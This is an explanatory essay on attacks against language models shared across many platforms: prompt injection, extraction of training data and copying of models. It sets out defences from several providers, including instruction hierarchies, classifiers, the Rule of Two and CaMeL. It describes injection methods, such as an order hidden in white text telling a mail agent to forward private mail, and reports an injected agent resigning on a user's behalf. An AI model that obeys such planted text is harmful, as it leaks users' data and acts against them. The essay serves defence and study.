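# Prompt injection, training-data leakage and model copying when one language model serves many platforms

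## How one language model serves many platforms, and three ways to attack it

A language model is a program that predicts which text comes next, and its provider is the company that trains and runs it. People usually reach the model through platforms, such as a mail app that drafts replies, a browser that summarises the open page, or a shop's customer-service chat. Many of these platforms send their requests to the same few models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes this pattern as common in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. It notes that a weakness in one model can affect many applications and their users, and that each application can add its own weaknesses, for instance by exposing its private data.

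Three kinds of attack exploit the use of one language model across many platforms. Prompt injection inserts an attacker's instructions into the text the model processes. Training-data extraction recovers passages the model stored during training. Model extraction uses the model's answers to build a copy of it.

### From a request to an answer

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of predictions, each token given the ones before it:

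P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training changes the weights to make this product large for the training documents. After that, the weights stay fixed until the provider trains the model further or replaces it. To write an answer, the software picks the next token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

The model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, so anything specific to one answer has to come from the context, which is all the text the model receives for that answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes how an application builds this context. A conversation is a list of messages, and the application gives each message a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages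 contain the model's earlier output, and tool messages contain whatever another program returned, such as a web page or search results. The software then converts all the messages into tokens, which the model processes as one sequence.

Tools make the process a loop. A system or developer message lists the available tools, and the model can write a message addressed to one of them. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model marks its turn as finished. A model that carries out a task in several such steps is an agent. Some steps, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have effects outside the conversation that are hard to reverse. Long-term memory also reaches the model through its context. Rehberger (2024) notes in *Trust No AI* that ChatGPT's stored memories enter the context of later chats.

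OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* ranks these messages by authority in what it calls the chain of command. The company's own rules come first, then developers' messages, then users' messages. Tool messages come last, with "No Authority". The model is supposed to treat an order inside a fetched web page as information about the page, and not follow it unless someone higher in the chain has delegated authority to that page.

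The application sets the role labels reliably enough, but whether the model follows the ranking depends on its training, and nothing in the software forces it to. When OpenAI tested how consistently its models follow the *Model Spec* as a whole, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures also cover matters such as tone and personality, so they do not measure resistance to injection, but they give an idea of how far models are from always following written rules.

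In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to explain why the labels hold so loosely. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which label a token was under. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Tokens from the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning when correctly labelled, and 83% with every label removed. Style overrode the label when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in the label for user text: the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

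That case study used a single model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured confusion to 70% at the highest. A rewording test makes it less likely that this correlation has some other cause. When the researchers kept the argument of a set of attack texts and removed only the imitated style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

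### Two forms of sharing

A company can run one assistant across its own products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works across a person's mail, files, calendar and Teams chats, and Google has put Gemini into Docs and Drive. In this arrangement, the products share a person's data, and material from several of them can end up in one context, next to text that strangers wrote. Copilot also has access to the user's name, job title and manager, as Rehberger reports, so an attacker can write an instruction that takes effect only when one particular person's assistant processes it. Connectors, which let a model read from or act in another service, extend the arrangement to other companies' products.

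The other form uses a programming interface, or API, through which outside companies send requests to a provider's model and build the answers into their own products. The sample conversations in OpenAI's *Model Spec* include a shop assistant, a maths tutor, a recipe app and a car-sales bot. One set of weights could serve all four, distinguished only by the developer's message. According to OpenAI, the model cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. Developers, in turn, may not know what system messages OpenAI has inserted.

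Companies that use the same model do not automatically share conversations. Each request has its own context, so pupils' conversations with the tutor do not appear in the sales bot's answers. One customer's words could still reach another if the provider trained on them, if a stored memory or shared document fed both contexts, or if the surrounding software failed. The companies do, however, share the model's weaknesses from the start. An attack developed against the recipe app may well work against the shop assistant, and NIST notes that some attacks even transfer from one model to another.

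### What each attacker controls and takes

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker takes | From where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Their own message to the application | The developer's hidden instructions, or behaviour the developer ruled out | The context and the application's tools |
| Indirect prompt injection | A page, email or file that the model will read for someone else | The user's private data, or actions in the user's name | The context and the services connected to it |
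| Training-data extraction | Queries | Passages of training text | The weights |
| Model extraction | Queries, usually many | A copy of the model's behaviour, or part of its weights | The weights, by inference from answers |

At least two people or groups discovered prompt injection before it had a name. Rehberger recounts that the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it command injection. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in the sentence instead. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can change what the database does.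 Applications on GPT-3 built their prompts the same way, by joining strings of text.

The analogy with databases does not extend to the fix. Databases accept the command and the visitor's text as separate parameters, and a program that uses this feature properly is safe. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but one OpenAI model of the time already took instruction and input in separate fields, and text in the input field could still hijack it. By April 2023 he thought a fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing architecture. Willison (2025) still attributed the problem to the architecture, because a model cannot distinguish tokens by their source once processing begins. Measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest a slightly different explanation, in which the labels do register inside the model, since a classifier can detect them in neutral text,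 but cues that an attacker controls register more strongly.

When the user was the only person typing, attacks did little damage, because someone who tricked a translation app into talking like a pirate mostly affected only themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a more serious version, in which the attacker never touches the application. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or a snippet that the victim copies and pastes, and a model later retrieves them on somebody else's behalf. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the browser, including text that the page's author had hidden from people. They compared letting such a model process untrusted text to running untrusted code.

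Training-data extraction targets the weights. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can perform about as well on new text as on its training text and still have memorised some passages. Around 2020 many researchers assumed that large models memorised little, because of this similar performance and because the training collections were enormous. Carlini's team sampled a great deal of text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model, and used several measures to pick out 1,800 possibly memorised passages. More than 600 were word-for-word training text, as GPT-2's creators helped confirm. One gave a person's full name, address, email, phone and fax number. Some of the extracted strings had appeared in only one training document.

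GPT-2's training data came from the public web, which limited the harm. A provider that trains on private conversations takes a larger risk. Carlini and colleagues warned that a chat system could give one user's phone number in reply to another user's question. Memorised text can leak without an attacker, and they found a memorised passage among the 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted training text from ChatGPT, a deployed product. Its further training as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

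Model extraction is the oldest of these attacks and predates large-language-model chatbots. In the mid-2010s, Amazon, BigML and others let customers train small predictive models online, and some let customers charge others for queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained models in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims' models, then tried to copy them using only queries. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a BigML decision tree took 4,013 queries. Both copies matched the originals on every input they tested. The services had made this easy by returning a precise probability with each answer. For the simplest models, each probability gave one equation in the unknown parameters.

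A competitor can use distillation, which means training a second model on a large language model's answers, even though a few hundred equations are not enough to solve for the original's weights. The provider, which paid for the original training, bears the immediate loss. Further harm may follow, because attackers who know a model's inner workings can mount stronger attacks on it, and NIST observes that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks.

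### Jailbreaks and exposed chat logs

A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the restrictions that a provider has placed on its model, for example to obtain instructions for making a drug. People often call this prompt injection too, but Willison (2024) objected to that usage. Under Willison's definitions, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text from elsewhere. NIST's earlier edition classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The 2025 edition treats a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection as two varieties of "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's main user.

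The same text can sometimes work as both a jailbreak and an indirect injection, so the two can't be separated perfectly. For a shared model, the useful difference is who gets hurt. A person who types a jailbreak wants the result, while in an indirect injection the user is the victim and usually doesn't know it happened. A model's record against jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a hostile email.

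Ordinary software faults can look much like the attacks in the table to the person whose data escapes. A caching error might show one customer the titles of another's chats, or a company might leave a database of transcripts open to the internet. The model plays no part in these failures, which can happen to any web service, and engineers can find the bug and fix it permanently. In the attacks, however, the model is working more or less as its makers built it.

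### The inbox example

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarise the inbox. The application assembles a context from the provider's system message, the developer's message (which lists tools for reading and sending mail) and the user's request. The model calls the reading tool, and the application appends the twenty emails it returns to the context as a tool message. Nineteen are harmless, but the last, from a stranger, contains an order to forward the user's private messages to an outside address, written in white text on a white background. A person who opened this email would see only an advertisement, but the model receives all the text, whatever its colour.

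The model now runs again over the whole context. Under OpenAI's rules, the stranger's sentence has no authority, so the model should output a summary, perhaps with a warning. The *Model Spec* gives a similar example, in which a user pastes in an article whose last line is an instruction to search the user's mail and forward any matches. The model should do the user's task, point out the odd line and send nothing unless the user confirms.

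If the model treats the stranger's instruction as the user's, it calls the sending tool instead. The later steps look normal because the call is well-formed and the email is sent from the owner's account. An attacker who has only the victim's email address can therefore get the private messages sent somewhere the attacker controls, which security researchers call exfiltration.

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) raised this problem for a prototype voice assistant that could search a user's mail and send replies. It has since affected a commercial product. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) relays how one email led a mail assistant to pass on the contents of dozens of others. The company has fixed the flaw.

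The stranger in the example takes nothing from the model's weights. The attack works even if the user's messages were never training data, so removing every personal detail from the training text would not make a provider any safer against it. Conversely, a platform with no connectors and no fetched content gives the stranger no way in, but its model can still output a memorised phone number to anyone who finds the right query.

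### Repeated tries

The hidden order will usually fail, so its chance of success matters, and so does the number of times the attacker can try. Let p be the probability that the assistant obeys on one occasion. The probability that it resists k independent tries in a row is (1 − p)^k, and the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an assistant fails once in 500 emails (p = 0.2%), an attacker who sends fifteen (k = 15) has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. After about 350 emails, the chance reaches 50%. If a filter stops 95% of attacks (p = 5%), an attacker who tries fifteen times has a 54% chance. Willison made the same point when he wrote that an attacker will find the remaining 5%.

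Sharing a model raises k, because an attacker can send the same email to every mailbox the model handles. If p = 0.2%, an email sent to 10,000 mailboxes would succeed about twenty times on average.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but they seldom are. Identical emails read by the same model tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true chance of at least one success lower than the formula gives. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and rewrites the email after each failure, raises p with successive tries, which makes the true chance higher. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit, because 3% per email and 3% per attacker allowed fifteen emails describe very different levels of security.

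## The view that providers can train and monitor the shared model to resist attack

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accept that they may never eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that engineers cannot solve it and move on. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

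The three companies nevertheless think they can make the remaining risk acceptable, like the risk of phishing in email. The aim stated in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) is to make attacks harder, costlier and more complex. An attacker who needs more skill and more attempts earns less from each success and is easier to notice. OpenAI hopes that people will eventually trust an agent with their browser as they would trust a competent, security-aware colleague.

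Sharing a model helps the defender as well as the attacker, because one repair can protect every mailbox the model handles. When OpenAI found a new class of attacks on Atlas, its browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent, through internal testing, it trained a new version of the agent and released it to every Atlas user. OpenAI also watches for attacks across its products and reproduces the techniques it sees. A small company running its own model would learn only from attacks on itself. However, a provider can repair the weights and its own filters but not the permissions that an outside developer has given a recipe app. Repairs must also arrive quickly, because a new attack works everywhere until they do.

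### Ranking instructions by authority

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and set out to train the model to rank instructions by priority. OpenAI's chain of command grew out of this work.

Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of training data. Where instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank, and the model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. Where instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For indirect injection, they treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to train a second model to plant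 disruptive instructions in search results. The first model then learned to answer as if those instructions were absent. The trained model resisted some kinds of attack it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, taking the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. Then

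Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each role can further restrict the responses that higher roles allow, but cannot permit responses they have ruled out. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer forbids giving away answers. If a pupil asks for just the answer, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should follow the developer's.

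Taken literally, the formula would not protect the inbox. The assistant can summarise the twenty emails and also forward the private ones, so the stranger's order does not conflict with the user's request and the assistant would follow it. The protection comes from the *Model Spec*'s separate rule that tool messages have no authority. A developer can get the same effect by forbidding the assistant to send anything unless the user asks, because the stranger's order would then conflict with the developer's instruction.

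Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on tasks that pair a simple high-ranked rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", with a gap for a lower-ranked message. An attacking model drafts a message for the gap, tests it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tests. GPT-5 Mini then answers the final version several times, and training makes the answers that follow the rule more likely. A short program checks the answers, because a model acting as judge makes mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit. The researchers kept the rules simple so that a failure would show that GPT-5 Mini had obeyed the wrong message, not that the task was too hard.

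A model could pass such tests by refusing everything, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model became more robust but refused much more. With these tasks included, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Quality fell slightly, with graders preferring the model to an older OpenAI model in 66% of chats, down from 71%.

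This kind of training makes correct role labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model that has learned to defer to privileged roles will also defer to hostile text that carries a privileged label. The application therefore has to stop outsiders from forging labels.

### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also mark the fetched text itself. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three ways to do this, each combined with an instruction not to obey the marked text. The simplest puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so the reminder repeats throughout the document. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a scheme such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decodes the document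 as it works.

Hines and colleagues advised against relying on start and end symbols, because an attacker who learns them can insert their own. Encoding gave the best protection, but GPT-3.5 made mistakes when decoding, so they recommended encoding only for more capable models. They measured large improvements on the GPT models of the time, although the attacks they tested only tried to make the model output a keyword.

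*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the general approach behind datamarking on Gemini 2.0 and found that it helped only slightly. A description of injection attacks placed before the fetched text did little better. A warning placed after the fetched text, telling the model not to reveal private information, worked much better. Its position may explain the difference, but the warning was also more specific. It could get in the way when a user does want to share something private.

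### Training on known attacks

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against earlier versions. Shi and colleagues generated many realistic conversations involving different tools and private details, ran automated attacks on them, and kept the injected texts that succeeded. For each of these texts, they ran the model with the warning in place and discarded any answer that still followed the attacker. They then trained the model to give the remaining answers without the warning. They kept some tools, including the calendar, out of the training data to test whether the resistance carried over to new tools. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose, placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude when it identifies them and refuses to comply.

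The supply of attacks limits this method, so OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find attacks on the Atlas agent. A harmful task such as a bank transfer can take the agent dozens of steps, and the attack's success or failure is clear only at the end. Reinforcement learning can handle this late reward. While reasoning, the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can use this record to revise the draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI does not publish the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker can learn more from a failed attack than an outsider can.

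One attack found in this way planted an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that human testers had missed. In Anthropic's experience, however, human researchers are consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks, so human testers are probably still needed.

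Google also uses automated attacks to put a number on the danger. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an agent can read and send email, and the user has mentioned a passport or social security number earlier in the conversation. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. If N is the number of test conversations, the estimate is

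attack success rate = (1/N) × (number of conversations in which the agent sends the secret to the attacker)

The attacker does not know the secret and must use one email that works across all the conversations. Shi and colleagues test several automatically written emails on conversations held back from the search and report the most successful one. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic about the model, since the hostile email always reaches the context and no outer safeguard intervenes. It does not measure an ordinary user's chance of losing data, which also depends on how many such emails people receive.

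### Classifiers and Google's Workspace layers

A classifier is a separate model or program that labels text or actions as safe or suspicious. Providers can use one to screen fetched text before the main model reads it. Google's classifiers for Workspace, its suite of office products, remove suspicious emails and files from the material Gemini uses. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a similar check leaves the text in place and adds a warning.

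OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that input classifiers usually miss the best attacks, which now read like ordinary office messages. Spotting one is like spotting a lie, often without the background needed to check it.

A detector can instead monitor the main model's internal activity. Shi and colleagues cite work on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. If a model starts to draw heavily on a sentence in an email and less on the user's request, it may be following instructions in the email. Shi and colleagues tested one such detector on a small open model to limit the computation needed. Customers who use a model through an API normally cannot see this activity, so only the provider can run the check.

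Other classifiers assess the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the fetched text, so instructions in a hostile page cannot reach it directly. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations, because they could make a bad action sound reasonable. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions it flags. The second stage cuts the share of harmless actions that are blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of missed attempts to send data out from 1.8% to 5.7% in an artificial test set. A provider can trade wrongful blocks against misses by adjusting a threshold, but cannot eliminate both that way.

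Google combines several of these methods in Workspace. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), input classifiers filter the documents, and Google adds reminders around the remaining text to keep Gemini on the user's task. Software then removes suspicious links from the answer and blocks outside images, whose addresses could carry private data to an attacker's server. Risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, can require the user's confirmation. Users also get a notice explaining why a defence blocked something.

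Gavish describes how Google keeps these layers up to date. Staff testers, automated attacks, paid outside researchers and public reports all feed one catalogue. Engineers reproduce each new attack and generate variants, then use some to retrain the classifiers and hold others back for testing. They can respond faster through a central policy engine, by changing a rule about links or tool calls without waiting to retrain a model. They then simulate attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the new defence switched on and off.

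### The inbox example with the defences in place

Together, the layers below show how this approach would handle the email that hides an order to forward private messages, though any given product may not have all of them.

| Layer | What it could catch | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | The stranger's email, before it reaches the inbox | An email that resembles normal business |
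| Input classifier | The hidden order, before the model reads it | An order worded as a routine request |
| Marks and reminders | Confusion between the email and the user's request | Text that imitates a trusted role convincingly |
| Trained model | The order itself, which the model reports and ignores | An attack unlike those in its training |
| Detector of internal activity | A shift from the user's task to the stranger's | An attack that leaves no familiar trace |
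| Action classifier | The forwarding, since the user asked only for a summary | Forwarding that seems to fit a broader request |
| User confirmation | The outside address, shown before anything leaves | A user who approves without reading |

Cleaning links and images would not help here, because the attack uses the mail tool. The wording of the user's request matters, because a request for a summary clearly does not call for forwarding mail, but "deal with my inbox" might. OpenAI advises users against such broad instructions for this reason.

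The argument for layers is that their failure rates multiply if the failures are independent. Suppose the input classifier misses 10% of hostile emails, the model follows the instructions in 5% of those, and the action classifier allows 6% of the resulting calls. Then 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0003, so three in 10,000 hostile emails succeed. In practice, wording that works against one model may well work against another, which is a good reason to keep the hostile text away from the action classifier.

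Layers of defense can still make a large difference. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's safeguards cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against its Opus 4.8 browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. But Guo and colleagues found that several extra checks made their newly trained model noticeably less useful for little gain on fixed tests, though a monitor on its answers did help against people who kept revising their attacks.

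A provider can also use training and monitoring against the model's other two weaknesses, leakage of memorised data and copying. To limit leakage, it would train the model to refuse requests to recite training text, and filter answers for long matches with that text or for strings that look like private details. Guo and colleagues' training tasks already include one that forbids personal information in answers. To limit copying, the provider would monitor accounts more than individual messages, because a single query from a copier can look normal. It would look for very large volumes of queries, unusually systematic questions or groups of accounts acting together, and then slow or close those accounts. These measures leave the memorised text in the weights, and a patient copier can still learn from every answer.

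### The objection that nothing is guaranteed

Critics object that training and monitoring only make a successful attack less likely. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that automated testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", in which a model that is easy to steer reads text from anyone. The evidence for a trained defence covers only the attacks someone has tried, while the fix for SQL injection works whatever the visitor types.

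Models have become better at resisting attack. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and a more general test found a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. Willison (2026) grants that training now seems to make attacks much harder. He would still not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because even after 6,000 failed attempts, a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

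A short calculation supports him. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.05% would still produce 6,000 straight failures about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.0005)^6000 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, an attack on 10,000 mailboxes could succeed in five of them. The 6,000 failures set no limit on the success rate of a new kind of attack.

The providers reply that people and spam filters give no guarantee either. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, so a small share still gets through. Human approval is a weak safeguard too, as Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), a company blog post, reports on an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers in which the testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. A fallible classifier is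 therefore an improvement for someone who approves requests out of habit.

OpenAI's analogy with scams on people is less convincing for a shared model, and The Decoder has called it misleading. Employees usually make mistakes separately, but a single email can deceive thousands of copies of one model on the same day. A phishing email that gets past a filter also needs a person to act on it, while an agent may act at once.

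OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker but expects some customers to lie successfully anyway, so it has the payment system cap refunds no matter how persuasive the customer is.

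## The view that the flaw is in the design and access must be limited

A payment system's cap on refunds limits the loss even when a customer has completely fooled the worker issuing them. Many security researchers would protect language models mainly with limits of this kind. They assume that people who can put text in front of a model will sometimes take control of it, so a builder should decide in advance what a hijacked model could do and enforce that limit in ordinary software. They accept that training and classifiers make attacks rarer, but would not let anything important depend on them.

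### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, the attack it was named after. SQL injection could be fixed cleanly because a database can treat commands and data differently. With a parameterised query, a program sends the command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name to look for.

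A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. In David C's example, a recruitment tool tells a model to score CVs, then adds a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The developer thinks of the tool's text as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model predicts the next token from both. Role labels and training change how much the hidden line affects the prediction, but they can't stop the CV from affecting it at all, because the model needs to use the CV to score it.

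The right response to a sentence also depends on what the user wants. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that includes an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarize the document should treat that instruction as content, but an agent asked to work through the document's steps should send the report. This problem doesn't arise in a database, where a customer's name is never supposed to be a command.

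David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

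He also advises logging tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries and the failed ones may give an early warning. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become part of many websites, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course.

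His claim that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions is a little too strong, given that Ye and colleagues could detect role labels inside one. But a learned tendency to respect a label doesn't enforce a boundary, and the case for limiting access depends only on the lack of an enforced boundary. The argument shows that there is no guarantee against attacks, but doesn't establish how often they succeed.

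### The three conditions and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. The mail assistant in the inbox example meets all three on its own. Many tools that cannot send messages still meet the third condition, because loading an image or opening a web address can be enough to send information out.

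An agent can also meet the three conditions by combining tools from different companies. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connectors, encourages this. Each vendor can secure its own tool, but none of them controls the combination, so Willison concludes that users have to avoid it themselves, though this is a lot to ask of ordinary users.

Willison, in his weblog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest condition to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but there are fewer ways for data to get out. OpenAI's security chief says the mode is for people at elevated risk and takes away some functions. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings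 don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Such limits can be flawed. Claude's web-fetching tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a site on which the model's choice of links spelled out the user's name. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. Unlike a model's susceptibility to persuasion, this was an ordinary design error that engineers could fix by changing a rule.

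Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as sending data. A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three properties.

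Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant. Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment that holds nothing sensitive. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the third restriction is much use to someone who wants a summary of a real inbox, because the first skips strangers' emails and the second leaves no real emails to summarise.

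An agent's configuration can change during a session if the change blocks the attack. For example, an agent could browse the web first and gain access to internal systems only after permanently losing its ability to communicate. Meta warns that an agent that follows the rule can still give misinformation in its answer, and that a user may confirm an action without thinking.

### Six patterns for building agents

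The Rule of Two applies the same limits to a whole session. A design can be less restrictive if it controls which pieces of text influence which actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted input an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so they describe six ways to build more limited agents.

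| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any fetched data | Change the content of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
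| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any untrusted data arrives | Falsify values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

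To illustrate map-reduce, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a hostile file could make it send other files to the attacker. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice, the hostile file can at worst be wrongly counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved with a fake invoice.

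Context minimisation guards against manipulation by the user. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database query, and the software then removes the message from the context before the model writes the quote.

### How CaMeL handles the inbox

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and stores its answers under names such as "email-summary-1". The privileged model can use these names without seeing the answers.

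Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. When the quarantined model looks for the address, a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model never sees the hostile line, but it still sends the document to the attacker.

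CaMeL, which the same researchers designed, adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and tags each value with its source and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities, and a value computed from another value inherits that value's history. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

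For the inbox example, in which the user wants a summary of twenty emails, the program might be:

```
emails  = read_inbox(20)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
show_to_user(summary)
```

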